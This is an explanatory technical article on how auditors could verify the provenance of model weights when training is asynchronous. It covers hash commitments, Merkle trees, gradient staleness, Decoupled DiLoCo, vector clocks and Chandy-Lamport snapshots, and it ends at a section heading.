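# Verifying where model weights came from when training was asynchronous

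## Training runs, auditors and the evidence that links weights to a history

Verifying a model's provenance means checking how a neural network got its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. A developer sets the weights by training, a long series of small adjustments, each based on a portion of the data. The finished file contains no readable record of these adjustments, so anyone who wants to know which data the developer used, or how much computation, must either trust the developer or ask for evidence that the developer gathered during training.

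An auditor checks a trainer's claims about a training run without having to trust the trainer. Many papers call the trainer the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier". Suppose the auditor receives a 26-gigabyte file that holds 13 billion weights at two bytes each, with a statement that the trainer started from random weights, ran this code on these documents in this order, and produced the file after 100,000 updates. The auditor can load the model and confirm that it works. But a trainer who slipped a forbidden dataset into the last 500 updates, or who started from a competitor's model, could supply the same statement with a file that looks much like this one.

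Large training runs use many machines. In an asynchronous run, the machines don't have to wait for one another, so they may hold different versions of the model at the same moment. This makes the auditor's job much harder. Most published methods assume that all machines advance together.

### One training step

A step begins with the current weights, W_t. The machine takes a batch B_t, a small portion of the training data, runs the model on it and measures the error with a loss function L. It then computes the gradient, g_t = ∇L(W_t; B_t), which gives for each weight the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into changes, produces the new weights. In its simplest form the rule is

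W_{t+1} = W_t − η g_t,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change.

Most optimisers in practical use also have a memory. One with momentum keeps a running value m for each weight and updates both:

m_{t+1} = β m_t + g_t, and W_{t+1} = W_t − η m_{t+1}.

Suppose a single weight equals 1.0, with η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and a gradient of 2. If m was 0 before the step, it becomes 2 and the new weight is 0.8. If m was 5, it becomes 6.5 and the new weight is 0.35. The starting weight, data and code are the same in both cases, so an auditor who has the weights but not m cannot recompute the next step. Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, keeps two running values per weight, so it stores twice as many numbers as the model does.

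In *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a step as f(θ_i, s_i, d_i) = (θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}), where θ is the weights, s the optimiser's values and d the batch. The full training state, meaning everything a machine needs to continue the run, also includes the position in the data and the random seeds, since many models switch off random units during training. When machines send updates over a network, it includes any updates still in transit as well.

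### The synchronous sequence

In a synchronous run, every machine starts step t with the same weights, W_t. Each computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, the machines average their gradients, and all of them apply the same change. No machine begins step t+1 until step t is complete. The run therefore produces a single sequence of weights, W_0, W_1, ..., W_T, however many machines take part. This still holds if each machine stores only a slice of the model, because the slices from step t together make up a single W_t.

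With a numbered sequence, the auditor can check that the starting state is the declared one, that every transition follows the declared rule, and that the delivered file matches the end of the sequence. Liu and Sharma count the invalid transitions, meaning the steps i at which (θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) differs from f(θ_i, s_i, d_i). They treat separately the case in which every recorded transition is valid but the delivered weights appear nowhere in the record, which could happen if a trainer documented one run correctly and delivered the weights of another.

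Repeating the run is the obvious way to check all this, and it costs roughly as much as the original. Researchers are therefore interested in evidence that lets an auditor check less.

Asynchrony can make the middle part of the check reject honest steps. Suppose a machine reads W_100, and three updates from other machines arrive while it is computing. Its own update then turns W_103 into W_104, although its gradient came from W_100. The number of intervening updates, here three, is called the update's staleness. An auditor who applies f to W_103 will get something other than W_104 and count the step as invalid, unless the declared rule also takes the older version as an input. This is an inference from Liu and Sharma's definition, not one of their results. They tested their system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, with two standard methods of synchronous training.

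### Hashes, trees and chains

An auditor who checks only part of a training history needs to know that the trainer will not rewrite the rest in the meantime. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that share one. If a trainer publishes the hash of a checkpoint (a saved training state) and later produces a different checkpoint in its place, the hashes will therefore not match.

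Such a value is a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment. It must be binding, so that the trainer cannot later match it to different content, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content. A bare hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who can guess the content can hash the guess and compare. Adding a secret random number to the content before hashing prevents this.

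A run produces many checkpoints, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with one value. Take four training states, S_0 to S_3, saved at the start and after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 updates. The trainer hashes each one together with its number, then hashes the results in pairs:

- h_0 = H(0, S_0), h_1 = H(1, S_1), h_2 = H(2, S_2), h_3 = H(3, S_3)
- a = H(h_0, h_1), b = H(h_2, h_3)
- r = H(a, b)

The trainer publishes only the root, r. If the auditor asks for the third state, the trainer sends S_2 with h_3 and a. The auditor computes h_2 from S_2, then b from h_2 and h_3, then H(a, b), and compares the result with r. Two extra hashes are enough here, and twenty would be for a million states. Each leaf includes its state's number, so the trainer can't pass off S_1 as S_2.

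*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing a provider that trains a model to order, uses a tree of this kind. Each leaf contains an index, a step number and the training state at that step. The provider posts the root after training, and the protocol picks the intervals to audit only after that, so the provider cannot tailor the endpoints to the selection. However, the root does not protect against changes that the provider makes to its records before posting it, and the provider has the whole training period to make them.

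A trainer can extend a hash chain during the run. The trainer sets c_0 = h_0, then c_1 = H(c_0, h_1), c_2 = H(c_1, h_2) and c_3 = H(c_2, h_3), publishing each value once it is computed. Replacing S_1 afterwards would change c_1, c_2 and c_3. The chain fixes the order of the states, and the trainer doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. But checking an early state against the latest value requires recomputing every link in between, whereas a tree requires recomputing only a few hashes.

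Liu and Sharma build a signed chain of this kind, with a record for each update. Each record contains short fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimiser values before and after the update. The "after" fingerprints in one record must match the "before" fingerprints in the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update between them.

Publishing commitments takes few resources, but the trainer has to keep the data behind them or be able to regenerate it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), points out that recording every layer at every step needs storage proportional to the number of layers times the number of steps. Its system groups layers and steps into blocks and stores only the values at the boundaries. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so 48 layers in blocks of eight need seven stored boundaries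 per step instead of the twelve needed without sharing. The overhead is still large. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites the system's reported training overhead of 11–36% and storage of 179–304 gigabytes per 2,048 samples for a model with 14 billion parameters.

A valid commitment shows that the data the trainer reveals now is the data the trainer fixed earlier. If somebody else recorded the time of publication, it also shows how much earlier. It does not show that training produced the data, because a trainer could take finished weights, invent three plausible earlier states by blending those weights with random noise, and hash all four into a valid tree.

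*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger with a Merkle root over document identifiers, commitments to the first and last weights, and a hash chain between them. An auditor recomputes the root and the chain, compares both sets of weights with the expected ones, and checks that the recorded evaluation results are consistent with the entries. According to the paper, these checks establish that the evidence is intact and traceable but do not verify that the training computation was correct. To verify the computation, the auditor needs a way to confirm that each state produced the next, such as re-execution, a mathematical proof of the computation, or hardware that monitored it.

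### Who wants the check

Governments have the broadest interest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a domestic case, where a regulator oversees companies within its borders, and an international one, where states or an international body check compliance with an agreement. The rules could cover total training computation, the content of the data (such as code for exploiting security flaws), the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or performance on agreed tests. They could also combine these, for example by limiting test performance only for runs above a certain size.

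Rules based on training computation already exist in some form, but the means to check compliance do not. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that governance frameworks increasingly use cumulative training computation to identify high-impact models, while enforcement depends on self-reporting. Self-reporting is worth even less between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre operator give the complete training transcript, which documents the history of the run, to a data centre that both sides trust. That data centre would then re-run parts of the training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

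Balan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for transparency and often for third-party audits, while companies want to protect their models and data. Commitments help somewhat, because a company can publicly bind itself to a fixed set of records and reveal them only to a regulator.

A company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model may worry about whether it got the training it paid for, since it sees only the finished model and the invoice. Xia and colleagues point out that the provider may have skipped part of the customer's data or used different settings. Such savings are hard to detect from outside because a model trained on 80% of the data may well pass the customer's tests.

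Scientists also want this check. Liu and Sharma consider a reader of a machine-learning paper who wants to confirm that the test questions were not in the training data but cannot afford to repeat the training run.

Partners in a shared run pool their machines, and no single party controls them all. Each partner has a stake in the final weights but directly sees only its own share of the work. Asynchronous training suits shared runs because a partner with slow machines or a poor connection need not hold up the rest. But sharing a run also increases the number of parties whose conduct the others have to take on trust.

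### What the auditor may assume

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on who might be at fault. In the mildest case, the trainer is honest but the system is faulty. For example, a data loader restarts after a crash and repeats a thousand batches, or a failing chip returns wrong numbers. The trainer's logs may be incomplete or mistaken, but they are not meant to deceive, so the auditor can use them to help locate the fault. Hashes work well here because no one is altering the record to hide the errors.

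A dishonest trainer may invent records as well as break the rules. Shavit treats the trainer as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from a violation but will commit one only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the auditor's task easier in one respect, because a good chance of detection may be enough to deter such a trainer even if some individual violations would go undetected. The framework still aims to hold up against government hacking groups, who can attack the hardware and the supply chain as well as the software.

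Liu and Sharma also assume a malicious trainer who controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, and may collude with the program that produces the evidence. Their guarantees depend on the trainer being unable to break the hashes and signatures, and on the auditor knowing the true initial state. The fast version of the system also depends on the trainer being unable to forge or alter an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and it is much less reliable than the cryptographic ones, because obfuscation slows an attacker down but a state with time and money may defeat it.

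In the remaining case, an honest trainer depends on machines run by dishonest participants. A participant might send random numbers instead of a gradient and collect payment for work it never did, or send updates designed to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. The trainer then needs to audit the machines before anyone else can usefully audit the trainer. The trainer's logs can reliably show what arrived and when, but not how a remote machine produced its numbers or whether it read the version of the weights it reported. False version reports are hardly an issue in a synchronous run, since every machine is supposed to use the same version. In an asynchronous run, several versions are legitimate at once, so a false report can pass for ordinary delay.

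### How much of this exists

In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that made the whole path from data to model output verifiable, although separate methods covered parts of it. A year later Peigné and colleagues still found no technical means of verifying frontier training. They estimated that a deployable proof of concept for their own design was about 36 months away and listed thirteen open research and engineering problems. Distributed training also creates a policy problem, because rules that rely on finding large concentrations of chips become less effective if developers can spread a run over many sites. The *Summary* (2026) of recent workshop papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, includes one on how far distributed training threatens the governance of computing power, with suggested countermeasures.

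For an asynchronous run, the auditor first has to establish whether there is a definite state to verify. Suppose the auditor asks for the model as it stood at noon on the tenth day. One machine holds version 50,000, another is still working from version 49,997, and a third has sent an update that has not yet arrived. If there is a definite state, the next question is whether the auditor can check that it came from the declared data, code and updates.

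## What staleness does to the weights

A machine that works from an old copy of the weights computes a correct gradient, but for weights the model no longer has. If its update has a staleness of s, the training step becomes

W_{t+1} = W_t − η g(W_{t−s}),

where g(W) is the gradient at weights W. With s = 0 this is the ordinary step. To recompute a stale update, an auditor needs two versions of the model: the read version W_{t−s}, which gives the gradient, and W_t, from which the trainer subtracted it.

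A model with a single weight, w, shows the effect. Its loss is w²/2, so the gradient equals w. Training starts at w = 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and two machines contribute one update each. If both read the weight before either update, both compute a gradient of 1.0, and the weight falls to 0.90 and then to 0.80. If the second machine reads the weight after the first update, it computes a gradient of 0.90, and the weight ends at 0.81.

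Both runs are legitimate. They start from the same weight, apply the same rule and make the same number of updates, and they differ only in when the second machine read the weight. A trainer who didn't record when that happened can't tell an auditor whether to expect 0.80 or 0.81. In this example later updates would shrink the gap, because the loss has one minimum and both runs move towards it. That isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where two runs that diverge early may end with quite different weights.

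Staleness also limits how large a step the trainer can take. On the same loss, each fresh update multiplies w by 1 − η, so the run converges for any learning rate between 0 and 2. If every update is one version old, the upper limit drops to 1. At η = 1.5, a run with fresh updates goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and converges. A run with stale updates goes from 1 to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6, and the swings keep growing because each update corrects an error that an earlier update already corrected.

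### When the order of updates matters

Once the machines have computed two gradients, the order in which they arrive doesn't affect the resulting weights under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, apart from rounding. The trainer subtracts both gradients from the weights either way.

With momentum, the order in which gradients arrive changes the final weight. Suppose η = 0.1, β = 0.9, the momentum buffer m starts at 0, and the gradients are 1 and 3. If the 1 arrives first, m becomes 1 and then 3.9, and the weight falls by 0.49 in total. If the 3 arrives first, m becomes 3 and then 3.7, and the weight falls by 0.67. The earlier gradient counts almost twice because it is still in the buffer at the second update. Adam is also sensitive to order, through both of its running averages. A learning rate that declines during the run also makes earlier gradients count more.

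Clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit. If the limit is fixed and the trainer clips each gradient separately, the order of the gradients still doesn't matter, but it does if the limit adapts to recent gradients. Grouping can matter even with a fixed limit. Two gradients of length 0.8 in the same direction are both under a limit of 1, so applying them separately moves the weights by 1.6 times the learning rate. If the trainer adds them first and then clips the sum, the weights move by only 1 times the learning rate.

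### Servers, shared memory and limits on delay

In the simplest asynchronous design, a central parameter server holds the weights. Machines fetch a copy, compute a gradient and send it back, and the server applies each gradient as it arrives. Dean and colleagues (2012) trained large networks this way in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. The gradients can be stale by any amount, but the server still produces one numbered sequence of weights, so the version used to compute each gradient can be recorded.

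The Hogwild! method (Niu et al., 2011) drops that orderly sequence by letting several processors write to the same memory without locks, which would make one processor wait while another writes. A processor may therefore read some weights from before another's update and some from after it. This mixture may never have existed as a version of the model, in which case s has no single value and an exact record of the schedule would need an entry for each weight.

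Ho and colleagues (2013) kept the server but limited the delay. A machine that gets a fixed number of steps ahead of the slowest one has to wait. An auditor can check whether any machine read a version outside the declared limit, but still has to learn which of the permitted versions each machine used.

### Pipelines with several versions in use

A model too large for one machine can be split into stages, each with a few consecutive layers. A batch passes forward through the stages, and the error signals then pass back through them. In a synchronous pipeline, some machines wait idle for others to finish. An asynchronous pipeline fills this idle time by starting new batches before applying the updates from earlier ones.

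PipeDream, which Narayanan and colleagues introduced in 2019, updates each stage as soon as that stage finishes its backward pass. The delay then varies from stage to stage, so a single update has several values of s. Each stage keeps old copies of its weights so that a batch's backward pass uses the same weights as its forward pass. Some later designs drop these copies to save memory. Their forward and backward passes can then use different versions of the weights, and the result may not be the gradient of the loss at any version.

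A successor, PipeDream-2BW, waits for a full batch before it updates and so gives every stage a delay of exactly one step. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, measured what this delay costs with ten optimisers. They trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters with and without the delay and compared the validation loss, the error on text held out from training. Some results for the larger model:

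| Optimiser | Synchronous | One-step delay | Delay with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, did very badly with a delay of a single step, judged against random variation between runs of around 0.001. Muon, a newer optimiser, was hardly affected. Higher momentum reduced the effect of the delay on every optimiser, perhaps because it makes each update depend less on the latest gradient. Smaller batches helped too. Making only the last part of the run synchronous barely helped, so a trainer can't rely on that to undo the effects of earlier staleness.

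The correction in the last column works on whole updates. Let u_t be the change that the optimiser derives from the gradient at step t. The delayed rule subtracts u_{t−1} at step t. By then the trainer also knows that the previous step should have used u_{t−1} but used u_{t−2} instead. Adding the missing difference gives

W_{t+1} = W_t − 2u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}.

With Muon and this correction, a 10-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously reached a loss of 1.906 after 200 billion tokens (word fragments), the same as a matching model trained synchronously. Without the correction, it reached 1.911.

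A constant delay makes auditing easier. If s is always 1, the declared rule determines which version of the weights each machine read, so no one has to log it. The auditor does need more of the training state, namely the previous version of the weights and, if the correction is used, u_{t−2}. These are inferences from the update rule. Zmushko and colleagues studied model quality and did not consider verification.

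Variable delays also harm the model more. When Zmushko and colleagues ran the original PipeDream schedule with Muon, the corrected version matched synchronous training at four stages, but at sixteen even the best setting increased the loss by more than 0.03. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports better results with variable delays. Its method uses a form of momentum that extrapolates where the weights are going, and it beat a synchronous pipeline in tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters. But Zmushko and colleagues cite the same work for a loss increase of more than 0.2 at sixteen stages, so the favourable result may not hold for deep pipelines.

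The company Pluralis applied the same kind of momentum to SWARM, a pipeline system for machines that join and leave over the internet. Its paper *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* reports up to 45.9% less training time with no loss of quality, based on the company's own tests on WikiText, a small dataset. In this design, machines update their weights locally and synchronise only occasionally, so two machines serving the same stage can hold different weights.

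### Local training between updates

Other designs let machines train separately for much longer. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, each machine takes the shared weights θ, performs many ordinary steps on its own data and ends with weights θ'. It then sends back the total change, δ = θ − θ'. A central server averages the changes from all machines and passes the average, as if it were a gradient, to a second optimiser called the outer optimiser. The original method is synchronous, because the server waits for every machine.

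Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, had the server apply each update as it arrived. Each machine ran 50 local steps per update, so a stale update summarises 50 steps. They used four machines of unequal speed and a model with 20 million parameters. The asynchronous runs did better than the synchronous ones without momentum in the outer optimiser, but worse with Nesterov momentum, which gave the best results in both settings.

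Unequal speeds were only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues gave all four machines the same speed, so that their changes arrived together, the asynchronous version still lagged. The server applied the changes one after another, and with momentum that is very different from applying their average once. With β = 0.9, no earlier momentum and four identical changes g, a single step on the average moves the weights by 1.9g times the learning rate. Four separate steps, by the paper's formula, move them by about 12.1g times the learning rate. The four steps also keep only 66% of any earlier momentum, compared with 90% for the single step, so lowering the learning rate alone can't repair the difference.

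Shrinking stale changes, or discarding those more than ten updates old, barely helped. It helped more to apply the momentum with a delay and give slower machines fewer local steps. With both measures, models of up to 150 million parameters matched synchronous training for the same number of updates and took less time to train.

The server in these experiments chooses which part of the data a free machine gets next. It picks at random but favours parts that have fallen behind. Timing therefore affects both which documents go into an update and which weights the update starts from, so an auditor can't check the data sequence separately from the schedule.

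### Decoupled DiLoCo, step by step

Google DeepMind's most developed asynchronous system dates from April 2026. The Decoupled DiLoCo team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide a large cluster into learners, each a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model, and add a central process, the syncer, which merges the copies. A run goes as follows:

1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data and never waits for the others.
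2. The syncer merges the model in pieces. The team divides the weights into 24 fragments, and one fragment comes up for merging at each step, so every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps.
3. After every step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
4. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
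5. The syncer then holds on a little longer, for a grace window, so that more learners can take part. A merge may take up to two learner steps without slowing anyone down. If a step lasts 10 seconds, and gathering the quorum and merging together take 12, there are 8 seconds to spare, and the window uses some of them.
6. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported in time and gives each a weight equal to its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step.
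7. It computes how far each learner has moved from the last global version of the fragment, combines these differences, and applies an outer step with Nesterov momentum.
8. It sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives, and carries on.

The weighting favours learners that processed more tokens in total and more tokens per step. A learner that processed 2.4 million tokens in 24 steps counts twice as much as one that processed 1.2 million in 12 steps, and four times as much as one that processed 1.2 million in 24. For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths and directions of the differences separately, because the learners tend to move in almost unrelated directions and a plain average of 16 such differences would be only about a quarter as long as each one.

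The merged weights therefore depend on which learners made it into the window. If a slow network link keeps one learner out, the syncer gives that learner zero weight and the run continues with a slightly different model. As in the 0.80 and 0.81 problem, the weights also depend on which versions were read. The team designed checkpoints and event logs for the system, which could help an auditor find out what happened.

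The team tested the grace window with eight learners on two types of chip. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added another 10% of variation artificially. With a quorum of all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on vision benchmarks. A quorum of one raised useful time to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7 because the syncer was mostly merging one learner at a time. Adding the grace window kept useful time at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. A short wait seems to prevent most of the drop in scores, at least for this model of 2 billion parameters.

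### Availability before consistency

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper justifies its design by analogy with the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. Roughly, if the network splits such a database into parts that cannot communicate, it must either stop answering some requests or risk giving answers that disagree. For training, the paper takes consistency to mean that every chip sees the same synchronised weights, availability to mean that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance to mean that it continues when connections are slow or broken. Standard training puts consistency first, so one failed chip can stop all the others. The paper argues that large runs should give up some consistency to keep going.

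This is an argument about priorities, and the team do not prove a theorem about training. It assumes that a model, unlike a bank balance, can tolerate some disagreement between copies, and experiments have to test whether it tolerates enough. The ranking also has a drawback that the team's benchmarks can't measure, which is that most verification methods assume the consistency this design gives up.

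The main experiment trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens under simulated failures. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. They modelled goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. Goodput was 88% with eight learners, compared with 58% for elastic data-parallel training, a synchronous method that drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest.

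The 1.2 million chips were simulated. The team used thousands of physical chips and shrank the real batches to match the simulated failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement on DeepMind's website, gives a more striking comparison of 88% with 27%, but its baseline cannot continue with fewer chips after a failure.

The benchmark scores come from models that the team actually trained. Under the heaviest failures in this experiment, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the elastic baseline. It also roughly matched standard training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Results were more uneven after further training for practical use. The Decoupled DiLoCo model without failures scored 35.4 on a test of school mathematics, against 23.8 for the standard model, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a broad test of knowledge. A developer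 can conclude from similar scores that staleness did little harm, but similar scores are not evidence of similar weights, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from them about which training history produced the model.

### Whether Decoupled DiLoCo avoids stale gradients

According to the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, the method, unlike other forms of asynchronous training, never has to update a model with a gradient computed on an earlier version of its parameters. This is true of the steps inside a learner, which computes each gradient on its current weights and applies it to those same weights, so s = 0 for every local step.

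Staleness can still affect the merged weights. According to the same paper, learners recovering from a failure rejoin with stale parameters and optimiser values. Suppose the syncer has lowered a weight from 1.0 to 0.80, while a learner that missed this merge has trained from 1.0 to 0.90. The syncer's formula subtracts 0.90 from 0.80 and gets −0.10, so this learner's contribution pushes the global weight back up, although all its own gradients pointed down. The example follows from the formula and doesn't show how often this happens, and a low token count would reduce such a learner's influence. Still, an auditor can't take the claim about gradients to mean that the run is free of staleness.

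### How much training is asynchronous today

Synchronous training remains the norm for the largest models. Douillard writes that training a frontier model traditionally depends on identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation, and that this is highly effective for today's best models. Zmushko and colleagues write that PipeDream-2BW has seen limited adoption, and they knew of only two earlier studies that used asynchronous pipelines to pre-train the usual type of language model. Standard software is also synchronous. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* explains that every machine must exchange gradients at each step, so losing one normally brings down the whole job.

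Many current large models are mixtures of experts, which gives developers another reason to keep machines close together. These models use only some of their weights for each token and keep the experts on different chips. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for this, argues that the constant traffic between experts requires a tightly coupled system. But that traffic stays inside one copy of the model, and Decoupled DiLoCo, which has been used to train mixture-of-experts models, keeps each copy within a learner.

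A training run spread over several sites can be fully synchronous if the links between them are fast enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that several AI companies already train across more than one data centre, partly because it is hard to get enough power in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* mentions that Google trained its first Gemini model this way, and that Microsoft signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. Neither source shows that the training was asynchronous, with machines updating the model without waiting for one another.

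Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes these linked data centres of large companies from scattered machines that train together over the internet. Training runs over the internet have been much smaller. In June 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) put the frontier of distributed training at roughly 10 to 30 billion parameters and reported on DiLoCoX, a Chinese method intended for models with more than 100 billion. These figures also cover distributed training whether or not the machines wait for one another.

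The largest published models whose pre-training was clearly asynchronous have about 10 billion parameters. They are the 10-billion-parameter model of Zmushko and colleagues and a 12-billion-parameter model that Douillard and colleagues trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Companies may be doing more than they publish, and there seems to be no public survey of their practice. Asynchrony is more common in reinforcement learning after pre-training, where *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard.

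## When an asynchronous run has a well-defined model state

The weights file that a trainer delivers is always well defined. It holds one number for each weight, and a hash identifies those exact values, however many machines took part and however stale their updates were. The model's state is harder to define earlier in the run, for instance when an auditor asks for the model as it stood at noon on the tenth day.

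The machines' separate states may not fit together into one state of the whole run. Even if they do, the training rule may never have acted on that state, because weights can be well defined even if no machine computed a gradient from them.

Telling every machine to save its state at noon doesn't help much. Suppose a learner's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the syncer's. The syncer saves its state when its clock reaches noon, then merges a fragment 20 milliseconds later and sends it to the learner. The fragment arrives after 10 milliseconds, so the learner loads it 20 milliseconds before its own clock reaches noon and it saves. The learner's saved state therefore contains a fragment that the syncer had not yet produced when it saved its own state.

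### Ordering events without a shared clock

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) sets out his happened-before relation, written a → b. It is the smallest relation that satisfies these rules:

- If a and b occur on the same machine and a comes first, then a → b.
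- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Suppose learner A sends a fragment to the syncer, the syncer merges it, and learner B loads the result. A's sending happened before B's loading, although A and B never communicated directly. But the step that A takes while the syncer is merging is concurrent with the merge. Neither can have influenced the other, because no message could have carried the effect of one to the other in time.

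Machines can work out this relation from numbers using a vector clock, which Mattern described in 1989. Each machine keeps a list with one counter per machine. It raises its own counter at every step and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it keeps the larger number in each position from its own list and the attached one.

Suppose a run has a syncer and two learners, A and B, and each clock lists its counters in the order (syncer, A, B). A takes a step, which makes its clock (0, 1, 0), and sends a fragment to the syncer. The syncer merges the fragment, which makes its clock (1, 1, 0), and sends the result to B. B has already taken two steps, so its clock is (0, 0, 2). It loads the merged fragment and takes another step, which makes its clock (1, 1, 3). Meanwhile, A has taken a second step, and its clock is (0, 2, 0).

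Event X happened before event Y if X's clock is no larger than Y's in any position and smaller in at least one. So A's first step, (0, 1, 0), happened before B's third, (1, 1, 3). A's second step, (0, 2, 0), is concurrent with B's third because its clock is larger in the second position and smaller in the other two.

### Which saved states fit together

An auditor can describe a moment in the run by making a cut, which means choosing one point in each machine's history and including everything up to that point. A cut is consistent if it includes the sending of every message whose receipt it includes. A consistent cut can include a message's sending but not its receipt. Such a message was in transit, and a complete snapshot has to save it along with the machines' states.

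Saving states that form an inconsistent cut is harmful. Suppose one weight in a fragment has a global value of 1.0. At step 1,000 the syncer merges the fragment, gets 0.80 and sends it to learner A, which trains it down to 0.78 and saves its state. The syncer last saved at step 999, when the value was still 1.0. If the whole system then crashes and restarts from these files, learner A resumes with 0.78 and the syncer with 1.0.

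The syncer reaches step 1,000 again and measures A's distance from the global value as 1.0 − 0.78 = 0.22. A's own training accounts for only 0.02. The other 0.20 comes from the merge that the syncer no longer has a record of, so the run applies that merge a second time as if it came from A's training. An auditor starting from these files would also find no event that could have put 0.80 into A's memory.

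An auditor can detect the mistake by comparing vector clocks. A's saved clock has 1,000 for the syncer, but the syncer's saved clock has 999 for itself. A set of saved states forms a consistent cut exactly when no machine's clock has a higher number for another machine than that machine has for itself. Checking this for a syncer and eight learners takes 72 comparisons.

Finding a consistent set of checkpoints is harder if the machines save independently. If an auditor replaces A's latest checkpoint with the one before, the syncer may already have merged something that A sent after that earlier checkpoint. The syncer then has to go back too, which may leave another learner too far ahead of it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* considers letting each worker save at fixed intervals of its own step count, but rejects the idea because restoring consistency can mean rolling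 back all the way to the start.

### The Chandy-Lamport algorithm, marker by marker

The standard solution is Chandy and Lamport's 1985 algorithm from *Distributed Snapshots*, which records a consistent snapshot while the system keeps running.

They motivate it with two processes that pass a single token (an object like a relay baton, not a piece of text) back and forth. If someone records the sender while it holds the token and the channel just after the token has left, the combined record contains two tokens. If someone records the channel before the token leaves and the sender afterwards, the record contains none. In a training run, these errors correspond to an update that is counted twice and an update that is lost.

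To avoid both, the record of a channel must contain exactly the messages that were sent before the sender recorded its state and had not yet been received when the receiver recorded its own. Each process marks the boundary by sending a message called a marker down every outgoing channel after it records its state and before it sends anything else. The marker does not affect the underlying computation.

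With a syncer and learners A and B, a snapshot goes like this:

1. The syncer records its own state and sends a marker to A and another to B. It then goes back to work, but keeps a copy of whatever arrives from the learners.
2. Just before the marker reaches A, A sends an update, u, to the syncer.
3. A receives the marker. Since it hasn't yet recorded its state, it does so now, notes that the channel from the syncer is empty, and sends a marker back before any further messages.
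4. The syncer receives u. It has already recorded its state but has not yet had A's marker, so it files u as a message in transit. It also processes u in the normal way.
5. The syncer receives A's marker and closes the record for that channel, which contains u.
6. B receives its marker, records its state and sends a marker back. Nothing arrives from B before this marker, so the syncer records that channel as empty.

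The snapshot consists of the three recorded states and u. In this snapshot, u is in transit, because A's state was recorded after A sent u and the syncer's state was recorded before the syncer received it.

The method requires channels that deliver messages without errors and in the order sent. If the syncer's next merged fragment overtook the marker, A would load the fragment before recording its state, which would recreate the faulty checkpoint. Messages may be delayed by any finite time. No coordinator is needed, and several processes may start a snapshot independently. If every process can reach every other through some chain of channels, all of them will finish even if only one starts.

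### A state that never existed

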